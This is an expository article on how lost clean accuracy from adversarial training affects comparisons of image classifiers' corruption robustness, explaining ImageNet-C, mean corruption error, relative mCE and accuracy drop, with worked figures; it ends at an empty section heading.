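# How to account for lost clean accuracy when comparing the corruption robustness of image models

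## Adversarial training, corrupted images and the loss of clean accuracy

Corruption robustness is an image classifier's ability to label images correctly when noise, blur, bad weather or compression has degraded them. Researchers developed adversarial training to defend classifiers against a different threat, small image changes that an attacker chooses to cause mistakes. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Anyone testing whether it also improves corruption robustness must decide how to treat this loss, and different choices can reverse the ranking of two models.

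### Clean images and corrupted ones

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm uses many correctly labelled images to adjust the weights and reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Developers then test the network on images not used in training. The share of unaltered test images it labels correctly is its clean accuracy, and the share it gets wrong is its clean error.

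Research in this field mostly uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32×32-pixel images, while ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10, and 1,281,167 training and 50,000 test images for ImageNet.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests of corruption robustness. ImageNet-C uses programs to corrupt each of ImageNet's 50,000 test images in 15 ways, at five levels of severity. This produces 75 versions of each image, or 3.75 million in all. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Each corrupted image has a clean original with the same label, so researchers can measure the effect of the corruption alone.

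| Group | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, enlargement of a small image, file compression |

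The corruptions range from barely noticeable to severe enough to ruin the image. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within each severity level, for example by giving each image its own fog cloud. They supplied one extra corruption per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for researchers to tune their methods on.

Small differences in method can make published averages hard to compare. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) counts 19 corruption types in the CIFAR version because it includes the spare types, and it puts brightness in the digital group. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* uses only the highest severity. Below, corruption error means the share of corrupted images a model gets wrong, averaged over all five severities and, where stated,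 over types. Corruption accuracy is the share it gets right.

An important rule of the test is that models should not be trained on the corruptions it contains. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure performance on corruptions that are new to the model, and earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur did not help with others. They allow the usual cropping and mirroring of training images, as well as other distortions such as uniform noise. The rule is easy to follow with a curated training set like ImageNet but much harder with images collected from the web, which already include blurred and noisy pictures, as *LAION-C* (2025) points out. A model trained on such images may score well because it has already seen similar corruptions. This is less of a concern for most comparisons of adversarial training, which use models trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

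### How adversarial training works

A change too slight for a person to notice can make a standard model, meaning one trained without any method to increase robustness, mislabel an image that it had labelled correctly. An attacker finds such a change by calculating how each pixel affects the loss and nudging all the pixels in the harmful direction. Adversarial training builds this attack into the training itself. The usual statement of the goal comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With the limit on the attacker written out, it is:

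$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the source of the images, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a change $\delta$ to the image can cause without exceeding the limit $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the images.

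Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so an algorithm called projected gradient descent approximates the solution. It starts from a random point within the limit, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any value that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps. The training algorithm then updates the weights using the altered image in place of the original, and generates new attacks on the updated network.

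The limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget, caps the size of the change to an image. The most common measure of size, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. The main alternative, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the summed squared changes, so under a fixed budget a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. With a budget of zero, the inner maximum disappears and the formula describes ordinary training.

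The adversarial training objective concerns the worst case within a small region around each image, whereas corruption accuracy is an average over damage, such as fog or blur, that does not depend on the model. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) notes that typical corruptions lie far outside this region. Any benefit would therefore have to carry over from the smaller changes used in training, and the paper reports no consensus in the literature on whether it does.

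### What it costs on clean images

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at five attack budgets and kept the rest of the training setup fixed. The last column below gives accuracy under an attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.09 | 0.00 |
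| 1/255 | 93.09 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 |

At the largest budget, the network loses 11 points of clean accuracy. Its error rate on clean images more than triples, from 4.91% to 15.93%. In return, it resists an attack that defeats the standard model every time.

Adversarially trained models generally have lower clean accuracy than standard ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with standard models matched by architecture. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and 7.6 points lower with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half the matches use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact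 matches alone, the loss ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points, so it is clearer that accuracy falls than by how much.

One explanation for the loss of clean accuracy comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which constructs an artificial problem where the loss is unavoidable. A classifier must guess a label, either +1 or −1. One feature of the data equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the many other features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these features and the shift is 0.03. Each is nearly useless alone, but averaging them cancels most of the random variation, and the average points to the correct label about 99.9% of the time. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours using that average.

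If an attacker can move every feature by 0.06, each faint feature points on average to the wrong label, and a classifier that uses the average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The one strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training produces this second classifier here. Its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than that of the averaging classifier, and more data would not help. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

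Real photographs may not resemble this problem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes lie. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels differs by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel value by 0.031, which is too little to make two such images identical even if both are changed. A classifier could therefore in principle classify every one of them correctly, even under attack. Yang and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on current training methods, which leave a wide gap between accuracy on training images and on test images. They narrowed this gap on two datasets by adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

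This argument shows that the images themselves do not make a loss unavoidable. It is a weaker guide to practice, because the perfect classifier in the proof uses distances to every image a class could contain, and nobody has those. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that such a classifier might exist. Standard models may still get their accuracy from fragile features, and lose some of it when training rules those features out. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives some support to both sides. In the artificial problem it studies, the trade-off remains even with unlimited data, but robust prediction also needs many more examples than standard prediction to come equally close to its own optimum.

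A third explanation concerns the decision boundary, the border between the regions of possible images to which a network gives different labels. Mądry and colleagues illustrated that a boundary must bend more to keep clear of a whole box around every training image than to separate only the images themselves. Small networks could not form such a boundary, and when trained against a strong attack they ended up giving every image the same label. Networks that can form one may still lose accuracy on new images, since a contorted boundary tends to generalize worse. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that some of the contortion is unnecessary. When they weakened the attacks on training images that already lay close to the boundary, clean accuracy improved and robustness hardly changed, which suggests that at least part of the loss is avoidable.

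Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when the training set is small, most visibly on handwritten digits. When they trained on the full datasets, clean accuracy fell, as it usually does.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

The loss of clean accuracy also raises the error on corrupted images. Hou and Liu's most heavily trained network gets 15.93% of clean images wrong, compared with 4.91% for the standard network. If fog changed none of their answers, both networks would have the same error rates on foggy images as on clean ones. The heavily trained network's corruption error therefore reflects both a general loss of accuracy and a response to corruption.

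*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) shows how much lost clean accuracy can matter. It reports results for a ResNet-50 that was trained on ImageNet and then trained further on adversarial images. This model's average error on ImageNet-C was 71.41%, against 58.06% for the standard model, but its clean error was also higher, at 32.18% against 20.87%. It was therefore 13.35 points worse on corrupted images and 11.31 points worse on clean ones. Subtracting the clean gap from the corrupted gap leaves about two points, but this may not be a fair measure of the effect on robustness either, because the standard model already misclassified many corrupted images and further training could not add those to its errors.

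The mixture can also hide a benefit. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured a corruption accuracy of about 74.5% for the standard model and 73.8% for one adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255. If the second network lost anything like the 11 points of clean accuracy that Hou and Liu recorded at that budget, corruption reduced its accuracy much less than the standard model's. With a budget of only 1/255, corruption accuracy rose to 82.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. Results from a single budget can therefore be misleading about adversarial training as a whole.

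What counts as robustness depends on why the models are being compared. Someone choosing a model for a roadside camera mostly wants correct labels in fog, and has little reason to care whether a mistake comes from the fog or from a generally weaker model. A researcher who wants to know whether adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fog needs to separate the effect of the fog from the model's general weakness. When Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their test, they recognized that a model whose error barely rises under corruption can still make more mistakes on corrupted images than a model that starts out better and degrades badly. The available measures are raw corruption error, mean corruption error, accuracy drop, relative mean corruption error, retention, the error ratio, comparisons of odds, counts of prediction flips, and effective robustness.

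## Absolute corruption error and mean corruption error

The simplest score for a model on corrupted images is its corruption error as it stands. If $E_{c,s}$ is the model's error rate on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error on one type and over all $n$ types is:

$$E_c=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}\qquad\qquad \bar{E}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}E_c$$

For ImageNet-C, $n$ is 15. Neither formula includes the model's clean error, so a mistake on a foggy image counts the same whether or not the model also fails on the clear original. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) points out that mean corruption error (mCE), the best-known score for ImageNet-C, is also an absolute measure. Its formula includes a division that is easily mistaken for a correction for clean accuracy.

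### How mean corruption error works

Some corruptions do more damage than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to make errors on different corruptions comparable before averaging them, so they divided a model's error on each type by the error of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the same type. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios:

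$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}w_c\,E_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{1}{E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_c}$$

Most papers print the result as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested scored 76.7%.

The denominator contains only AlexNet's errors, so the division adjusts for how hard each corruption is but not for the clean accuracy of the model under test. As the right-hand form shows, mCE is a weighted average of plain corruption errors, with more weight on the types where AlexNet made fewer errors. The weights below are calculated from the AlexNet errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published. Equal weights would be 6.7% each.

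| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | Weight | Share of total weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5 | 1.77 | 9.1 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 1.65 | 8.5 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 1.55 | 8.0 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 1.39 | 7.2 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 1.27 | 6.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 1.25 | 6.5 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 1.22 | 6.3 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 1.22 | 6.3 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 1.21 | 6.2 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 1.21 | 6.2 |
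| Contrast | 85.3 | 1.17 | 6.0 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 1.15 | 5.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 1.13 | 5.8 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 1.12 | 5.8 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 1.08 | 5.6 |

In mCE, one point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. This can cause a reversal, where two measures rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A has 5 points less error than model B on impulse noise, B has 4 points less than A on brightness, and the two are otherwise equal. A has the lower average error, but B has the lower mCE, because 4 × 1.77 is more than 5 × 1.08.

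A single corruption can also have a large effect on the score. SqueezeNet, a small network that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, has a slightly lower clean error than AlexNet but an mCE of 104.4%. About half of the excess over 100% comes from JPEG compression, where SqueezeNet makes 34% more errors than AlexNet.

If a training method lowers a model's clean accuracy by 10 points but leaves its accuracy drop, the fall in accuracy from clean to corrupted images, unchanged on every corruption, each corruption error rises by 10 points. Because the weights average 1.29, mCE then rises by about 13 points. With an unchanged accuracy drop, the 11.31-point gap in clean error that Amerehi and Healy reported would alone add 14.6 points of mCE.

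### Should general accuracy count?

The argument for absolute error is that people who use a model, in a roadside camera for example, are affected by its errors and not by how far its accuracy has dropped. Suppose one model has 5% error on clear images and 20% in fog, and another has 15% and 22%. The second model's error rises by only 7 points in fog, compared with 15 for the first, but the first still labels more foggy images correctly.

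Absolute error also shows when a model has become worse on both clean and corrupted images, which the ratio of corruption error to clean error can hide. If a change to a model doubles its clean error from 10% to 20% and its corruption error from 30% to 60%, the ratio stays at three, while mCE doubles. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which adapts these measures to predictions from faulty sensor data, gives this as a reason to keep scores that use a fixed reference model.

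The main objection to absolute error is that it counts general accuracy as robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich's own results show this. Multiplying each of their published ratios by AlexNet's error recovers the plain errors, which average 78.9% for AlexNet and about 61% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's average is 18 points lower, but its clean error is also almost 20 points lower. Its accuracy therefore drops slightly more under corruption, by about 37 points against AlexNet's 35. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the progress in mCE, and proposed a second measure, relative mCE, to track the drop.

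Absolute error is useful for choosing a model, because the 18 points mean that ResNet-50 labels many more corrupted images correctly, whatever the reason. mCE also doesn't simply track clean accuracy. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar clean errors (31.0% and 30.2%), but their mCEs are 93.5% and 84.7%. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4% against 76.7%). However, mCE can't isolate the effect of a training method, because the same mCE can come from high clean accuracy with a large drop or low clean accuracy with a small one. At a minimum, the clean error needs to be reported with it.

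The argument from the user's experience supports plain error better than it supports mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the real world. Someone who knows how often fog, blur and noise affect a camera's images should therefore weight the errors by those frequencies. The weights in mCE come from AlexNet's error rates instead. They would match a user's experience only if 9.1% of the corrupted images had altered brightness, 5.6% had impulse noise, and so on down the table, and there is no reason to expect that mixture. An unweighted average is also arbitrary, but it is an error rate that a reader can interpret directly.

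### One name for several quantities

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any reference model would do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong. If the reference is always wrong, every weight is 1 and mCE is the plain average error. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) explicitly uses this option and still calls the result mCE. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) also labels a table of plain CIFAR-10-C errors "mCE".

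The same ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but an average error of about 61%. On ImageNet-C, if a model's errors are proportional to AlexNet's on every corruption, its mCE is its average error divided by 78.9%, or multiplied by 1.27. Ordinary networks come close to this factor. For example, a ResNet-50 in the benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran for their survey has an average error of 53.6% and an mCE of 68.0%.

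The conversion is useful because many papers report only one of the two figures. Wang and colleagues collected published ImageNet-C results for 25 methods of improving robustness. Fifteen have only an mCE, seven have only an average error, and three have both. For two of those three, the mCE is 1.27 or 1.28 times the average error. The third, AFA, has an mCE of 68% and a listed error of 46.2%, a factor of 1.47. The most likely explanation is that 46.2% is the share of images the model classified correctly, since an error of 53.8% would fit the mCE almost exactly.

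Even two correct mCEs for the "same" model may differ. The ResNet-50 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark has an mCE almost 9 points lower than Hendrycks and Dietterich's, although both use AlexNet as the reference. It was trained better and has a clean error of 19.9% instead of 23.9%. At 1.29 points of mCE per point of error, the 4-point drop in clean error would account for about 5 of the 9 points.

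### Changing the reference model

For ImageNet-C, researchers can all divide by the same AlexNet errors, which *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reprints to six decimal places. On other datasets they choose their own reference, and recent papers have chosen very different ones:

- Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, trained networks to predict the mCE of other networks from their weights. Their reference is a ResNet-18, and they average over 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.
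- Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026), in *uTHCD-C*, tested nine networks on handwritten Tamil characters with ten corruptions and a network called VGG16-BN as the reference. The mCEs range from 75% to 185%, although the networks have similarly high clean accuracy.
- *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, using 49 corruptions. On each dataset the reference is the model with the lowest clean accuracy, which is 85.3% on one dataset and 31.2% on the other.
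- *RECAP* (2026), which reports relative mCE, does use AlexNet, but a version adapted to its own task that gets 2.1% of clean images wrong. The original AlexNet got 43.5% wrong on ImageNet.

An mCE of 80% means something different in each of these papers. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues note that the choice of reference cannot change how models rank on any single corruption, because all their errors are divided by the same number. It can change how they rank on the average across corruptions, and this is more likely with an accurate reference because its errors vary more from one corruption to the next.

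*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that a standard Wide-ResNet has 6.0% error on brightness and 46.7% on impulse noise in CIFAR-10-C. With this network as the reference, a point of error on brightness would count almost eight times as much as a point on impulse noise. With AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C, the factor is 1.6. The weighting can change whether adversarial training appears to improve robustness. The adversarially trained network in the same paper has a lower average error than the standard one (19.1% against 23.7%), but with the standard network as the reference its mCE works out at 114%, which is worse than the standard network's 100%.

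### Which corruptions and severities go into the average

Many recent papers report plain accuracy without a reference model. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with two methods that adapt it during testing, TDA and the paper's own PTA. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C is 25.7% for CLIP, 25.8% for TDA and 26.3% for PTA. Normalizing by AlexNet's error on each corruption would keep this order but more than triple TDA's lead over CLIP, from 0.08 to 0.29 points, because TDA does better than CLIP on pixelation and worse on noise. Under either measure, the differences are too small to be strong evidence that one method is more robust.

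Plain averages also differ in which corruptions and severities they include. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) averages over all five severities and 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10, including the extra types. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses the standard 15 corruptions of ImageNet but only the highest severity. The choice of severity greatly affects the result. Ford and colleagues' standard Wide-ResNet misclassifies 9.6% of foggy images across all five severities, but 23.4% at the highest severity alone.

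### How the images were stored

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artifacts. Some researchers instead run the corruption code themselves and pass the images to the network without saving them first. People can hardly see the difference, but it can greatly change a network's score.

Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise. On the most severe Gaussian noise, applied in memory, it was 57% accurate. On the published files for the same corruption and severity it was 10% accurate. They also compared it with a standard Inception v3 in both formats:

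| Accuracy (%) | Standard, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Standard, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, all severities | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Contrast, lowest severity | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Fog, lowest severity | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| Fog, highest severity | 51.0 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 |

Training on noise appears to bring a gain of 27 points on Gaussian noise in one format but under 4 points in the other. For mild fog and mild contrast changes, the two formats lead to opposite conclusions. The noise-trained network seems to have learned to handle the specific noise the code generates, and compression changes that noise enough to remove most of the gain.

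CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files store uncompressed pixel values. For ImageNet-C, a fair comparison needs one image format for all models, including the reference. Ford and colleagues note that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested on the JPEG files. Anyone who applies the corruptions in memory and divides by the published AlexNet errors therefore mixes two tests and will usually get an mCE that is too low. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, avoided the mismatch by taking both their images and their AlexNet errors from the same earlier paper, and they printed the average error next to the mCE.

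## Accuracy drop and relative mean corruption error

The accuracy drop is a model's clean accuracy minus its corruption accuracy, in percentage points. Because accuracy and error add up to 100%, it also equals corruption error minus clean error. If $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean error, the drop on corruption type $c$ is:

$$D_c=E_c-E_{\text{clean}}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{c,s}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

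Because each corrupted image has a clean original, the accuracy drop equals the share of images that the model labels correctly only when they are clean, minus the share that it labels correctly only when they are corrupted. Images that it mislabels in both versions raise its absolute error but don't affect the drop.

### How relative mCE works

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a score that gives credit to models that degrade gracefully, which mCE can fail to do when such a model has a high clean error. Relative mCE therefore replaces the errors in the mCE formula with accuracy drops, both for the model and for AlexNet:

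$$\text{relative mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{c,s}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{c,s}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{D_c}{D^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_c}$$

AlexNet again scores 100%, and lower is better.

The formula in Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper lacks the brackets around the two subtractions. So does the one in its first version, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. Read literally, it subtracts the clean error once from a sum of five corruption errors. The published results show that the subtraction happens at every severity. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 has an average error of 70.9% and AlexNet 88.6%, and their clean errors are 23.9% and 43.5%:

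$$\frac{70.9-23.9}{88.6-43.5}=\frac{47.0}{45.1}\approx 1.04$$

The published score is 104%, while the literal reading would give 83%. Later papers such as *RECAP* include the brackets.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses "relative mCE" to mean the plain accuracy drop, with no reference model, instead of this ratio. ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0% by the original definition and about 37% by the 2021 definition.

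Many results include neither the accuracy drop nor the relative mCE. The ImageNet-C leaderboard, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists only mCE and clean error. A reader can still estimate the average drop by multiplying the mCE by AlexNet's average error of 78.9% and subtracting the clean error. For ResNet-50 this gives 36.6 points, close to the 37.1 points calculated from its errors on the individual corruptions.

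### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

The first reversal appeared in the paper that introduced both measures. The average drops below are calculated from its published scores.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Average drop (points) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 35 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 40 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 43 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 43 | 122.9 |
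| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 39 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 37 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 37 | 105.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE falls from 100% to 76.7% while relative mCE rises from 100% to 105.0%. The contrast is larger for VGG-11, which has a lower mCE than AlexNet but the highest relative mCE in the table. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that, from AlexNet to ResNet, "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed".

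This is accurate for the average drop, which is only 1.7 points larger for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. The 5-point rise in relative mCE makes the difference look larger because one extra point of drop on every corruption adds about 3.3 points to the score.

However, the two networks differ widely on individual corruptions, and these differences largely cancel in the average. ResNet-50's accuracy drop is 38% smaller than AlexNet's on brightness and 21% smaller on fog, but 46% larger on elastic distortion and 32% larger on JPEG compression. Elastic distortion and JPEG compression account for the whole increase in relative mCE, since the average over the other 13 corruptions is 99.8%.

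The conclusion also depends on measuring robustness by points lost. AlexNet gets 56.5% of clean images right, so it can't lose more than 56.5 points. On impulse noise it loses 48.8 points, which leaves it with 7.7% accuracy. ResNet-50 loses about 53 points but starts from 76.1%, so it still gets about 23% right. Its relative score on this corruption is 107%, which is worse than AlexNet's, even though it labels three times as many of the noisy images correctly.

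The pattern did not hold for networks that combine features from many layers or parallel branches, which Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested. Relative mCE was 92.8% for DenseNet-121, 88.6% for ResNeXt-50, 84.6% for DenseNet-161 and 80.1% for ResNeXt-101. ResNeXt-50 has only one point less clean error than ResNet-50, which would account for about 1.3 points of mCE, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower. Better clean accuracy therefore explains little of that improvement. All these networks date from the 2010s, so the finding that robustness had barely changed applies to only part of that decade, not to image classifiers in general.

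### When absolute error and the drop disagree

Suppose a researcher compares an adversarially trained model with a standard one on a single corruption. Let $\Delta E_{\text{clean}}$ be the first model's clean error minus the second's, and let $\Delta E_c$ be the same difference on corrupted images. The adversarially trained model is worse by absolute error if $\Delta E_c$ is positive. Its drop minus the standard model's drop is $\Delta E_c-\Delta E_{\text{clean}}$, so it is better by the drop if $\Delta E_c$ is smaller than $\Delta E_{\text{clean}}$. Both are true exactly when:

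$$0<\Delta E_c<\Delta E_{\text{clean}}$$

Absolute error and the drop rank the two models differently when adversarial training raises corruption error, but by less than it raises clean error. The standard model then has the lower absolute error, and the adversarially trained model has the smaller drop. If corruption error falls while clean error rises, the adversarially trained model is better by both measures. If corruption error rises by more than clean error, that model is worse by both.

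Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Its corruption error rose by only about 0.7 points and its clean error probably rose by far more, so corruption error favours the standard model but accuracy drop probably favours the adversarially trained one. With a budget of 1/255, corruption error fell, so both measures favour adversarial training. In Amerehi and Healy's ImageNet results, corruption error rose by more than clean error, so both measures favour the standard model.

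The range in which the measures disagree is as wide as the loss of clean accuracy. If two models have the same clean error, the one with the lower corruption error always has the smaller drop. If their clean errors differ, using the drop always shifts the comparison in favour of the model with lower clean accuracy, which can change the ranking.

A reversal in the other direction requires clean error to fall by more than corruption error, as it did between AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ten of the 15 corruptions. On Gaussian noise, for example, corruption error fell by 17.7 points and clean error by 19.6, so the accuracy drop grew. On fog, corruption error fell by about 28 points, so ResNet-50 is better by both measures.

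The condition also holds for plain averages over corruptions, but it is only approximate for mCE and relative mCE because they weight the corruptions differently. The difference in weights alone can cause a reversal between the two scores.

### Does a smaller drop mean more robustness?

Relative mCE treats a model with a smaller accuracy drop as more robust, so it favors a program that ignores the image and picks one of ImageNet's thousand classes at random. The program is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its drop is zero. Its relative mCE is therefore 0%, far better than that of any network above, even though its mCE of about 129% is worse than any of theirs.

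Nobody would deploy such a program, but a milder version of the problem affects usable models. Suppose ResNet-50 answers at random on one image in five, whatever the image shows. Since the random answers contribute nothing to the drop, the drop shrinks by a fifth on every corruption:

| | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNet-50 with one random answer in five | 60.9 | 87.2 | 84.0 |
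| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 66.4 | 84.6 |

Replacing some of ResNet-50's answers with random ones gives it about the same relative mCE as DenseNet-161, which is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Adversarial training does not randomize answers, but the example shows that the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy can shrink simply because a model becomes less accurate. A smaller drop after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the drop shrinks by more than the lost accuracy would cause.

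An operator who already has a model and knows its clean accuracy can still use the drop to see how many more mistakes to expect on a foggy day. The drop becomes a problem when someone uses it to choose between models with different clean accuracy.

In *From Code to Field*, de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) make a comparison of this kind for plant disease. They trained five networks to classify photographs of mango leaves as healthy or as showing one of seven diseases, and tested them with 19 corruptions. They chose ResNet-101 as the reference because it had the lowest clean accuracy.

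| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 31.9 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.9 | 105.3 | 135.9 |
| Xception | 2.1 | 94.5 | 260.7 |
| VGG-16 | 0.6 | 63.4 | 175.2 |
| LCNN | 0.5 | 48.9 | 134.7 |

ResNet-101 has the best relative mCE and the worst clean error. LCNN, a small network designed for this task, has less than half of ResNet-101's mCE, but its relative mCE is more than a third higher. A grower who chose by relative mCE would get a network that misdiagnoses almost a third of uncorrupted photographs. The scale can also cause confusion because lower scores are better. De Andrade and colleagues call ResNet-50's relative mCE of 135.9% "superior" to ResNet-101's, although it is worse.

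The ranking of current models that answer questions about images also depends on the measure. *VLM-RobustBench* reports mCE and its own "relative corruption error", which compares a model's degradation with how much the image contributes to its performance. Qwen models, which are highly accurate on clean images, tend to have lower mCE, while InternVL3.5 models, which have moderate clean accuracy, do better on relative corruption error. This measure has a different denominator from relative mCE, but it also favors a small loss of accuracy over high accuracy on corrupted images.

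### A low relative mCE with a high clean error

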